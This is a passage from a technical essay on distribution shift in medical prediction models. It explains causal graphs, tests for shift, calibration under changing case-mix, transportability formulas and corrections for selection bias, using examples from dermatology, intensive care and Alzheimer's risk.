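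Most predictors have so many inputs that hardly any two patients share the same X. Instead of matching patients on X, an analyst can fit one model with A as an extra input and another without it, then compare them on held-out data. If A improves the predictions, Y depends on A given X, which rules out covariate shift.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census records from California, with race and ethnicity as A. In one task, they predicted which people on low incomes had public health insurance, and adding A improved the predictions for nearly every group. In the other, they predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the gains were smaller. These smaller gains and a comparison of performance on reweighted data both suggest that the income data are closer to covariate shift, although nobody knows the true graph behind either dataset.

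### Two medical applications

Schrouff and colleagues designed a test for each arrow that might leave the shift variable D, which they write S. They start from a causal graph of the task and a modest amount of labelled target data. For each variable V, they test whether P(V | parents of V) is the same in source and target:

1. Split the source data and the target data into two parts each.
2. On one part, train a classifier to tell from V's parents whether a record comes from the source or the target.
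3. Use the classifier to weight the remaining records, so that the parents have the same distribution in source and target.
4. Compare the weighted averages of V over many random resamples of the data.

If the weighted averages differ significantly, they draw an arrow from D to V. Without the weights, an older target population would make every age-related disease look as if its mechanism had changed. When V is an image, they replace it with the output of a model trained on the source. As a check, they compared random splits of a single dataset and got false alarms at about the intended rate of 5%. They also removed some of the younger patients with one skin condition from the source, and the tests correctly flagged both age and condition.

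The first application was a model that recognises 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else, from photographs and patient information. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on about 12,000 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the US data and almost 13 in the Colombian data.

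They treated the task as anticausal, with the skin condition as a cause of the photograph. The tests gave D an arrow into every variable:

- **Age and sex:** the Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. The sexes were well matched.
- **Condition, given age and sex:** three conditions differed significantly in frequency.
- **Photographs, given condition, age and sex:** these differed too. In one group of older women with the same diagnosis, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia, though only 18 Colombian cases were available for this comparison.

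The second application used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients from the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital, and the target was 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. Patients in the cardiac units were older, and more of them were men (65%, compared with 50% in the general units). The frequencies of five earlier illnesses also differed after adjustment for age and sex, as did those of treatments after adjustment for age, sex and illnesses. Given these variables, laboratory results, vital signs and length of stay did not differ significantly.

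Schrouff and colleagues call both shifts "compound", meaning that D has arrows into several variables. This is not quite the same as complex shift. If demographics, illnesses, treatments and measurements all count as inputs, the intensive-care results are compatible with plain covariate shift, because the tests found no change in the outcome given the inputs. Schrouff and colleagues are more cautious, probably rightly. The reason for admission, which the model could not use, differs between the units and affects nearly all the other variables, so it could be a hidden cause of change in the outcome too.

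The intensive-care model also shows the risk of correcting a fairness gap without accounting for the shift. In the general units, its accuracy differed by about 7 points between the best-served and worst-served age groups. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages, which reduced the gap to 0.8 points in those units, but the adjusted predictions had a gap of 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

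### What testing leaves open

Tests that involve Y need outcomes from the target, and a hospital that has just adopted a predictor has none. The analyst can then compare only P(X), which is not enough to identify the type of shift. In the example, covariate shift and complex shift produce identical unlabelled data, with shares of raised markers of 0.2 at a and 0.6 at b. Yet a patient at b with a raised marker has a risk of 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other. Outcome shift cannot even be detected this way, because it leaves P(X) unchanged.

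Even when outcomes are available, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Schrouff and colleagues say their method should be used to reveal potential problems but cannot establish which features are stable. It compares only averages, so it would miss a change that left the averages the same. It also cannot examine variables missing from one of the datasets, such as medical history and symptoms, which their US data included but their Colombian data did not.

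Adding inputs makes the problem worse, because conditional independence tests lose power as the set of conditioning variables grows, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) note in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. The limit is partly theoretical. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) discuss a theorem that Shah and Peters proved in 2020. It shows that if a test conditions on a continuous variable and keeps its false alarm rate to 5% for every continuous distribution, it cannot detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time.

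He and colleagues use an example to explain the difficulty. Two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus some independent noise. They are independent given C, but they look strongly dependent to anyone who does not think to check that digit. An analyst can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by making assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several that statisticians use, such as a known parametric model or a conditional distribution that changes smoothly with C.

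Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for most clinical measurements, and He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why the tests so often fail. They studied a popular family of tests based on kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. Most false alarms came from errors in estimating how each variable depends on C. Settings that made the tests more sensitive to real dependence also tended to produce more false alarms. These problems don't arise when a variable has only a few values, because the analyst can test within each value separately.

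The groups also need to overlap. If nearly all patients with certain covariates attend hospital a, and nearly all the rest attend b, few patients can be compared across the hospitals. Pfohl and colleagues show that adding A as an input then brings almost no benefit, whichever graph produced the data, because the group can already be predicted from X. The result looks like covariate shift, but the data contain little evidence for or against it.

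Finally, different graphs can imply the same independences, and then no amount of data will separate them by independence tests alone. Averin and colleagues give a set of three such graphs, which in the hospital example could be:

- A → X → Y: something about the hospital raises the marker, and a raised marker leads to the complication.
- A ← X → Y: ambulance crews take patients with a raised marker to b, and a raised marker leads to the complication.
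- A ← X ← Y: an early, undiagnosed complication raises the marker, and crews take patients with a raised marker to b.

In all three, Y is independent of A given X, and the data from hospitals a and b pass the test for covariate shift. Suppose the predictor moves to hospital c, where the local diet raises the marker. If the marker causes the complication, the risk at each marker value should stay the same. If the complication causes the marker, many of the raised markers at c come from the diet, so a raised marker there implies a lower risk than at a or b. Passing the test at a and b does not rule out this change in risk.

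Presentation shift implies Y ⊥ A, but so does the graph A ↔ X ↔ Y, where X and Y share a hidden cause and neither affects the other. Independence tests therefore cannot distinguish these two graphs. They also cannot distinguish the two complex shifts from each other, because neither implies any independence to test.

Reading a graph from test results also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. Averin and colleagues show how it can fail when a variable's direct effect on another exactly offsets its effect through a third. Similarly, hospital b might have frailer patients than hospital a but treat them sooner, so that the risk at each marker value is the same in both. If b then cut its early-treatment programme, the risks would differ. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with a few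 hundred patients, approximate cancellation would look the same.

### How common each shift is

For a long time, research on distribution shift concentrated on covariate shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned this emphasis in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five tabular datasets drawn from the US census and from records of taxi journeys and road accidents. They then applied models trained on one place or year to another, for example from California to Puerto Rico.

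To find out why accuracy fell, they used the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which moves from source to target in three steps. The first step reweights the source data to a shared distribution of X, which covers values common in both populations. The second keeps this distribution but replaces the source's P(Y | X) with the target's. The third replaces the shared distribution with the target's P(X). The change in error at the second step is the part due to the difference in P(Y | X).

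Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target. In 87% of these pairs, the change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the fall. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 80%.) The change accounted for 89% of the fall between California and Puerto Rico, and all of it when a model of taxi journeys was moved from New York to Bogotá. The main exception was a model of public health insurance moved from 2010 to 2017, where the change accounted for 13% of the fall.

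Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause, and one of their results supports this. An income model lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 points once they added English-speaking ability as an input. Much of what looked like a changed relationship between X and Y was therefore a difference in English-speaking ability, which the original model did not include.

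Covariate shift may be a fair approximation for demographic subgroups within one dataset, even where it fails between places. On five popular fairness datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It did nearly as well as the best model for the smaller group, which suggests that P(Y | X) was much the same in both. The public-insurance results of Pfohl and colleagues show that the approximation does not always hold.

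The 87% covers only pairs with a large fall in accuracy. A good model may lose little accuracy under covariate shift, so such cases would tend to be left out. The method also attributes lost accuracy rather than measuring how far P(Y | X) has moved. In the complex shift of the hospital example, a classifier that predicts the complication whenever the marker is raised is wrong for 16% of patients at a and 20% at b. The stepwise method attributes the whole increase to P(X), and the middle step lowers the error slightly, from 20.8% to 20%. Yet the risk is higher at b for every patient, so a predictor that reported a's risks would be wrong about all of them.

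In a later study, Reddy and colleagues examined eight tabular datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes and food-stamp receipt. They reported that P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) all differed between environments in every dataset, and they take this as a sign of hidden common causes. But any complex shift would produce the same result, as the last two columns of the hospital table show.

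The sizes of the changes that Reddy and colleagues report are also hard to accept. They measure each change as mutual information, which is how much knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about a variable. For the change in P(Y | X), seven of the eight values are close to 2 or above it, but mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed one bit. Their results are therefore better evidence that several distributions changed than of how much each one changed.

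Butler and colleagues state, without giving a count, that joint shifts, in which several parts of P(X, Y) change at once, are more common than not in healthcare. The two applications of Schrouff and colleagues are consistent with this, but both come from one study. Nobody seems to have surveyed clinical predictors the way Liu and colleagues surveyed census and traffic data.

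## Deciding whether a predictor can be used unchanged

A hospital that wants to adopt a predictor from elsewhere can start by checking the graph. The analyst lists every path from the shift variable D to the outcome Y. If the predictor's inputs Z block all of these paths, then Y is independent of D given Z, and

P_source(Y | Z) = P(Y | Z, D = source) = P(Y | Z, D = target) = P_target(Y | Z).

Pearl and Bareinboim call a relation directly transportable when it is the same in the source and the target, without any adjustment. Checking this requires no data from the target. But the source must include people with every combination of inputs that occurs in the target, because otherwise there is no estimate to carry over.

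*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) states the condition more plainly. Anything that influences the outcome must either be in the model or have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same inputs. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome must also be the same. The paper uses an old model to predict how patients would have fared without a new treatment, so it needs the condition only for untreated outcomes. If the target hospital has introduced an effective treatment that the source lacked, D has an arrow into Y and the predictor overstates the risks that patients there actually face, though it may still be right about their risks without the treatment.

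### Applying the check

No set of inputs can block an arrow from D directly into Y. In the graph D → X → Y, conditioning on the input X blocks the only path from D to Y, so P(Y | X) is the same in both populations. But if X and Y also share a hidden cause, X is a collider on the path D → X ↔ Y, and conditioning on X opens that path. P(Y | X) can then differ between the populations even though D affects Y only through X.

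The dementia model has this problem because the prescription is a collider between the clinic's policy and the patient's hidden neurodegeneration. A model that uses only the biomarker passes the check, but adding the prescription as an input opens the path. In the melanoma graph of Butler and colleagues, the photograph is a collider because both the ink and the skin affect it. A model that uses the whole photograph therefore fails the check, unless the developers remove the ink or keep the model from using it.

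Butler and colleagues also mention an old example from oncology, the "Will Rogers" phenomenon. A more sensitive scanner finds small tumours that earlier scanners missed, so doctors assign some patients to a later stage, although neither their health nor their treatment has changed. D points into the recorded stage, and the true extent of the disease is a hidden cause of both recorded stage and survival. The patients who move are sicker than those who remain in the early stage but healthier than those already in the late one. Survival therefore improves in both stages, and a predictor that relies on stage becomes too pessimistic.

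Failing the check does not mean that the risks will change, only that the graph cannot guarantee that they will stay the same.

### Risks, calibration and average performance

The check is about the true risks, P(Y | Z). People often confuse it with checking that the predictor's scores are calibrated in the target, or that its average performance there, such as its error rate or AUROC, will be the same as in the source.

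Suppose developers at hospital a have fitted their data perfectly, so their predictor returns 0.1 for patients without a raised marker and 0.6 for patients with one. Hospital b uses it unchanged. The error rates below are for an alarm that goes off whenever the predictor returns a value above 0.5.

| | Covariate shift | Outcome shift | Complex shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk at b | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
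| Share of b's patients with the complication | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Error rate at a | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Error rate at b | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC at a | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AUROC at b | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Under covariate shift, X blocks the path from D to Y, so every predicted risk is still correct at hospital b, but the error rate rises from 16% to 28%. It rises because hospital b has more patients with a raised marker, whose outcomes are harder to predict. The alarm is wrong for 40% of these patients, compared with 10% of the others. No other predictor based on the marker could have a lower error rate at b, so developers who looked only at the error rate might refit the model unnecessarily.

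Under outcome shift, the error rate falls slightly and the AUROC hardly changes, but every predicted risk is too low. If doctors gave a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 0.15, b's patients without a raised marker would not get it, because their predicted risk is 0.1, even though their true risk is 0.2. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on how the predictor ranks patients.

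Calibration can also fail when P(Y | X) is the same in both places. A cruder predictor might give every patient a risk of 0.2, the average at hospital a under covariate shift. It is calibrated at a but not at b, where 40% of patients have the complication. A predictor is guaranteed to stay calibrated under every change in P(X) only if it returns the true risk at each value of X.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proved that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only P(X) changes. The proof assumes that the score equals the true risk at every x, which is stricter than the paper's own definition of perfect calibration. The crude predictor satisfies that definition at *a*, but not the stricter assumption.

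### Prognosis and diagnosis

Van Amsterdam mainly asks which performance measures should stay the same when a model moves between, for example, a family doctor and a specialist centre. He defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism by which they produce effects stays the same. In prognosis, the inputs are usually causes of the outcome, so under such a shift P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Calibration should then hold, while the AUROC generally changes.

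In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms, so P(Y) changes between populations but P(X | Y) does not. At any given threshold, the model therefore keeps the same sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag). Its AUROC also stays the same, but the model is no longer calibrated.

To test the theory, van Amsterdam used data from a published review to compare the original AUROC of 342 cardiovascular models with their AUROC in 1,170 later validations. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The review also had no quantitative data on calibration, so the part of the theory about calibration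 remains untested.

Van Amsterdam also argues that a model looks more robust if only one of calibration and discrimination changes between settings than if neither does, and that no change in either proves the settings were not meaningfully different. The second claim is too strong, because under covariate shift in the table above, the predictor is calibrated at both hospitals and has the same AUROC, although a raised marker is three times as common at b. The equal AUROCs are a coincidence (with raised markers in 40% of patients, the AUROC would be 0.79), and van Amsterdam acknowledges in a footnote that such cases are possible. It is still sensible to ask how different a validation population was before being reassured by a good result.

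*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) similarly challenges the assumption that a model will generalise if it is well calibrated in an external validation. A validation at hospital b tests the model only against the differences between a and b, and the graph for hospital c may need arrows from D into other variables.

### An effect that predicts well

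A predictor can also perform well in the target without passing the check, as Jalaldoust and colleagues show with their three classifiers. In that example, C stands for the ten causes of Y, W for the noisy record of a hidden factor that flips some outcomes, and Z (here a single variable) for the near-copy of Y. D has arrows into C and W.

The classifier that uses only C passes the check. C blocks the path D → C → Y, and the other paths are closed because they run through colliders that the classifier doesn't use. Its error rate is 20% everywhere because the hidden factor flips 20% of outcomes at every value of C, but passing the check does not guarantee a constant error rate in general.

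Adding W opens the path D → W ↔ Y. The mechanism behind W differs in the target, so the error rate jumps from 1% and 4% in the sources to 49%. (The noise rates that Jalaldoust and colleagues give for W imply 1%, 2% and 50%, so the printed 4% may be a slip.)

The classifier that uses only Z also fails the check, because Z is an effect of Y and cannot block D → C → Y, but its error rate stays between 3% and 5%. Z copies Y nine times out of ten in every population, so this classifier can't be wrong more than 10% of the time, however C and W change.

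The risk of Y = 1 at a given value of Z can still change. In the example's target, about half of people have Y = 1, as do 95% of those with Z = 1. If none of the ten causes occurred there, only 20% of people would have Y = 1, and the share among those with Z = 1 would fall to 83%, while the classifier's error rate stayed at about 5%. A user could therefore rely on Z for a yes-or-no answer, but would have to correct for how common Y is to estimate a risk.

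### Re-measuring a few variables

A hospital whose predictor fails the check may not have to start again. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles study with dozens of variables to New York. If the cities differ in only a few mechanisms, it may be enough to re-measure a few variables in New York and use the Los Angeles data for the rest. Measuring fewer variables also reduces the number of people the new study needs. Pearl and Bareinboim call a statistical relation transportable over a set of variables if we can compute it for the target population from the source data, the graph and the target distribution of those variables.

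Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, use the example of an internet company expanding to another country. The company knows the ad format each customer saw (X), whether they bought the product (Y) and their age (W), which affects both. It wants to predict purchases from the format alone, so it needs P_target(Y | X).

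Suppose that only the age distribution differs, so the graph has D → W. The rules of probability give

P_target(y | x) = Σ_w P_target(y | x, w) · P_target(w | x)

and Bayes' rule gives the last factor as

P_target(w | x) = P_target(x | w) · P_target(w) / Σ_w′ P_target(x | w′) · P_target(w′).

Since D has no arrow into X or Y, P_target(y | x, w) and P_target(x | w) are the same as in the source. Writing P for the source distribution and substituting,

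P_target(y | x) = [Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(x | w) · P_target(w)] / [Σ_w P(x | w) · P_target(w)].

Only P_target(w) has to come from the new country, and a census can supply it.

The same formula works for the drug that raises the marker and protects against the complication, provided that the source hospital recorded who took it. If a survey finds that half of the target's patients take the drug, the earlier figures (risks of 10% on the drug and 30% off it, with the marker raised in 80% and 20% of people) give a risk with a raised marker of

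(0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.5 = 14%.

The hospital can make this correction to the source's 24% without any outcomes or marker readings from the target.

If the company instead changes how it chooses formats (D → X), it needs the new P_target(x | w) and can take the age distribution from the source. P(Y | X) changes because each format now reaches a different mix of ages, even though customers of a given age respond to each format as before. If people in the new country buy differently at the same age and with the same format (D → Y), the company has to estimate P_target(Y | X) from scratch.

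An analyst can sometimes choose which variables to re-measure. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, an analyst wants to infer X from Y in a new place where labelling data is costly. Only the mechanism that produces a third variable, V, from a fourth, W, differs there. Re-measuring V and W is enough, without new data on X or Y. If V is expensive to measure, the analyst can re-measure X and W instead.

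These derivations are hard to do by hand in larger graphs with hidden causes, so Correa and Bareinboim provide an algorithm that splits P_target(y | x) into factors, grouping variables linked by hidden causes. A factor keeps its source value if D has no arrow into its variables and the source data determine it. The remaining factors must be computed from the variables re-measured in the target. The analyst may even have to re-measure a variable that does not appear in P(y | x), while a change in some other variable may make no difference.

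If one of the factors is available from neither population, the algorithm fails. Correa and Bareinboim prove that no other method could succeed in that case without further assumptions, because two models exist that fit the graph and all the data but give different values of P_target(y | x). A larger sample would not help, though the analyst may still be able to bound P_target(y | x).

### Updating for a new prevalence

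Under label shift (D → Y → X), the analyst has to re-measure only how common the outcome is. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)].

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the same in both populations. Dividing the target's equation by the source's therefore cancels it and leaves

target odds at x = source odds at x × (target odds of Y / source odds of Y).

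If a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and half of the people tested have the disease, the probability of disease after a positive result (the positive predictive value) is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89, or odds of 8 to 1. If only 10% have the disease, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds after a positive result fall to 8 to 9, a probability of 0.47.

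This update can make predictions worse if the graph is wrong. If the complication raises the marker and affects 20% of patients at hospital a and 40% at b, the update correctly gives the risks of 0.23 and 0.80 found earlier for b. But the covariate shift in the hospital example produces the same two prevalences, and in that case the original risks are already correct for b. The update would then raise the mean predicted risk at b to 0.57, although only 40% of patients there have the complication.

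### Which figures to carry to a new setting

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, by Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, compares two common ways that medical researchers take a marker to a new population. For prognosis, they usually carry over the predictive values, which are the risks at each value of the marker. For diagnosis, they carry over sensitivity and specificity and combine them with the local prevalence. Some users of prognostic models adjust for prevalence by multiplying the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the prevalence odds in the two populations. This is the label-shift formula, so they are assuming, perhaps without realising it, that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations.

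The paper's main example is a gene variant, APOE ε4, that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In a simplified model, people get the disease if they have a cause U, which every case requires, and either the variant or an alternative cause V. In the source population, 25% of people have the variant, 30% have U and 15% have V. In the target population, the figures are 30%, 40% and 20%, and the prevalence of the disease rises from 10.9% to 17.6%.

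| | Risk with the variant | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the source | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Truth in the target | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Carry over predictive values | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Carry over sensitivity and specificity | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Shift all three causes equally | 38.2% | 7.7% |

The last row shows a new method that Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose for users who know only the prevalence in the target population. It multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same number, here 1.44, to reproduce that prevalence.

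Predictive values stay the same only if U and V are equally common in both populations, so that the variant accounts for the whole difference in prevalence. The conditions for sensitivity and specificity to stay the same are harder to justify. Sensitivity, for example, stays the same only if the frequency of V changes in proportion to the odds of carrying the variant.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios, and no method was always best. Carrying over predictive values worked perfectly when only the marker's frequency varied. When the three causes tended to rise and fall together, carrying over sensitivity and specificity worked better, and the new method worked best. But that scenario is close to what the new method assumes. The Alzheimer's example also favours the new method, because the odds of the three causes rise by similar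 factors of 1.29, 1.56 and 1.42.

The disagreement is about which variable D points to. Predictive values carry over when the graph is D → marker → outcome, and sensitivity and specificity carry over when it is D → disease → test result. Neither graph fits the Alzheimer's example, because dementia cannot cause a gene variant, and because U and V differ between the populations, which requires an arrow from D to the outcome. Adjusting for prevalence happens to be a good approximation in that example.

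For most prognostic models, an arrow from D into the outcome is hard to rule out. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk with up to 22 inputs. Using it unchanged elsewhere requires assuming that other causes of the disease, such as environmental exposures and the quality of preventive care, are the same there.

A count can sometimes rule out one of the options. If the variant alone explained the rise in Alzheimer's disease from 10.9% to 17.6%, 51% of people in the target would have to carry it. A survey would find that only 30% do, so we would know without following any patients that the predictive values must have changed.

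Diagnostic tests have a similar problem, because their sensitivity and specificity depend on whatever else affects the result. Van Amsterdam cites systematic reviews in which both vary with disease prevalence. One likely reason is that where the disease is more common, cases are also more severe and therefore easier to detect.

### Mechanisms that change only in part

Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues have criticised selection diagrams as too coarse, because an arrow from D allows any change in a mechanism and a missing arrow allows none. People often know enough to rule out some changes but not all. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, discuss Huitfeldt's example of an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of the people assigned to play die, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays,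 5% die. Something other than the game makes mortality higher in New York, so D has an arrow into Y. With that arrow, the diagram can't be used to work out how many people would die if everyone in New York had to play, even though a revolver works the same way in both cities.

Cinelli and Pearl reply that the analyst should split the mechanism of death into two parts. Let H stand for death from other causes and B for bad luck with the revolver. A person dies if H occurs, or if the person plays and B occurs. D now points into H but not into B. Among people in Los Angeles who would otherwise have survived, the game kills (17.5% − 1%) / 99%, or one in six. The same fraction applies in New York, so mortality there would be 5% + 95% × 1/6 = 20.8%. Assuming that the game multiplies the risk of death by the same factor in both cities would have given 87.5%.

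The calculation assumes that revolvers have the same number of chambers in both cities, that luck is independent of health, and that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. If the analyst drops the last assumption but still assumes that the game's effects on people who would otherwise have lived and on those who would otherwise have died are the same in both cities, Cinelli and Pearl's formulas give a range of 16.8% to 20.8%. Pearl and Bareinboim had already described their criteria as a "worst case analysis" and noted that assumptions of this kind would allow more results to carry over.

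The reply shows that a diagram can represent a partial change, but the analyst then has to know how the parts of the mechanism combine, and clinical mechanisms are rarely as well understood as a revolver. In the outcome-shift example, suppose hospital b has followed only its patients without a raised marker and found a risk of 0.2, compared with 0.1 at hospital a. If a raised marker causes complications independently of everything else, as the revolver causes deaths, the risk for b's patients with a raised marker is 0.2 + 0.8 × 5/9 = 0.64. If the marker multiplies the odds by the same factor at both hospitals, the risk is 0.77. If it multiplies the risk by the same factor, the risk would be 1.2, which is impossible. The true risk in the example is 0.8.

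## Correcting for how the training sample was selected

A predictor can give wrong risks in the target even when every mechanism is the same there, because some people may be missing from its training data. A bank learns who defaults only among the applicants it lends to, and a hospital may learn the outcomes only of patients who come back. The target is then the whole population, and the source is the part of it with S = 1. The selected records rarely contain any sign of the problem, and testing the predictor on a held-out part of them will not reveal it, because the same people are missing there too.

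### When the selected records are enough

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) show in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that, with no outside data, P(Y | Z) is recoverable if and only if the graph implies S ⊥ Y | Z. The predictor's inputs Z must therefore block every path between the selection indicator S and the outcome Y.

Bayes' rule shows why the condition is sufficient:

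P(Y | Z, S = 1) = P(Y | Z) · P(S = 1 | Y, Z) / P(S = 1 | Z).

If people with the same inputs are equally likely to enter the data whether or not they have the outcome, the fraction equals 1 and the recorded risk is the true risk. The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

recorded odds at z = true odds at z × k(z),  where k(z) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, z) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, z).

Among people with inputs z, those with the outcome are k(z) times as likely to enter the data as those without it. Selection does not change the risks when k(z) is 1 for every z.

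Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary by showing that, for every graph in which it fails, two models can produce the same records but have different risks in the population. For example, suppose that half of all people have the outcome, whatever their inputs, and that the records include 80% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. Two thirds of the people in the records then have the outcome. The records would look the same if two thirds of the population had the outcome and selection did not depend on it. Both models fit a graph with the arrow Y → S, since an arrow allows an effect of zero. No method can tell from these records whether the risk is 1/2 or 2/3, however many people they contain.

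The condition can fail even if the outcome has no influence on selection. Suppose that older people are more likely to enter the data and that both age and the unrecorded protective drug raise the marker. The graph then contains the path

S ← age → X ← drug → Y.

X is a collider on this path, so a predictor that uses only X opens it. Among people with a raised marker, older people are typically less likely to be on the drug, because their age can already explain the marker. The records contain too many older people, so they overstate the risk associated with a raised marker. Adding age as an input blocks the path, so P(Y | X, age) is recoverable.

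These results apply to methods that assume nothing beyond the graph. James Heckman's 1979 correction avoids the impossibility by assuming that the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed. Many machine-learning methods assume that the analyst knows each person's probability of selection. Bareinboim and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. In a study of a training programme, for example, high earners may report their income more often than low earners, but nobody may know by how much. An analyst who knows the selection probabilities only within a range can still bound a predictor's loss.

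### What outside data can rescue

If the condition fails, data on a few variables from the whole population may be enough to repair the estimate. Let C be a set of variables that the analyst has measured in the selected records and also, together with Z, in the population. If Y ⊥ S | Z, C, then

P(y | z) = Σ_c P(y | z, c, S = 1) · P(c | z).

The first factor comes from the selected records and the second from the outside data, which do not need to include the outcome.

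In the earlier example, a quarter of patients at hospital a are frail and the overall risk with a raised marker is 0.60. If the hospital learns the outcomes of 80% of frail patients but only 40% of the others, frail patients make up 40% of the records, and the recorded risk is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.66. The hospital can replace the 40% with the true 25% and get back to 0.60 if it noted everybody's frailty and marker on admission.

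C does not have to contain the direct causes of selection. If frail patients return more often because the hospital gives them follow-up appointments, recording frailty is enough, and the analyst does not need to know who had an appointment. Bareinboim and colleagues also show how to check whether a suitable C exists without trying every combination of variables. The analyst takes all the variables measured in both datasets that are ancestors of S, Y or the inputs. If these variables and Z together do not separate S from Y, no smaller set of the measured variables will either.

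In a graph with many variables, estimating P(c | z) directly is awkward. In *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (2023), Boeken and colleagues use ordinary regression instead. They call C "privileged information" because it is available for training but is not an input to the final predictor. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, describe the method and use bank lending as their running example. Applied to a bank that wants to predict default from income, it has three steps:

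1. Among people who received a loan, regress default on income and on the other variables that influenced the lending decision, such as spending and existing loans.
2. Use this regression to predict default for everyone in a second dataset, which covers people with and without loans but has no repayment records.
3. Regress the predictions on income alone.

According to Hafer and Marx, this approach clearly outperformed two alternatives that Boeken and colleagues also tried, one based on weighting and one that combined weighting with regression. Hafer and Marx's own version for linear models gives the same answer on average, with less random error.

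If the bank can use spending and existing loans as inputs when the predictor runs, it can stop after the first step. In either case, the bank must have lent to some people of every kind, or the first regression has to extrapolate. The lending decision also must not depend on anything unrecorded that predicts default, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant. The bank could not detect this kind of dependence from the selected records.

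When the outcome Y directly affects selection S, no choice of C can make them independent, because conditioning on other variables cannot block the arrow Y → S. The analyst then needs outside information about Y. If Y is the only direct cause of selection, S is independent of the inputs Z given Y, so P(Z | Y) is the same in the records as in the population. If the analyst also knows the prevalence of the outcome in the population, the update used for label shift gives P(Y | Z). This holds whether the marker causes the complication or the complication causes the marker.

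### Odds ratios

The odds ratio survives selection on the outcome even without a known prevalence. For a yes-or-no marker, it is the odds of the complication with a raised marker divided by the odds without one. If selection depends only on Y, the factor k is the same at both marker values and cancels:

recorded odds ratio = (true odds at X = 1 × k) / (true odds at X = 0 × k) = true odds ratio.

A sample selected by disease status can show how strongly an exposure is associated with the disease, though not how common the disease is. Epidemiologists have relied on this since at least the early 1950s in case-control studies, which recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group who don't.

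The odds ratio is also symmetric in X and Y, so it is recoverable if S is independent of either variable given the other. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, generalised this to a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Bareinboim (2014), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, sets it out for graphs that contain the arrow X → Y. The odds ratio between X and Y is recoverable exactly when there is a set W of measured variables, possibly empty, that meets two requirements:

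- S is independent of X given Y and W, or independent of Y given X and W.
- The analyst can remove the variables from W one at a time, each being independent of X given Y and the variables still left, or independent of Y given X and the variables still left.

The first requirement makes the odds ratio within a level of W the same in the records as in the population. The second makes this within-level odds ratio equal to the odds ratio for the whole population.

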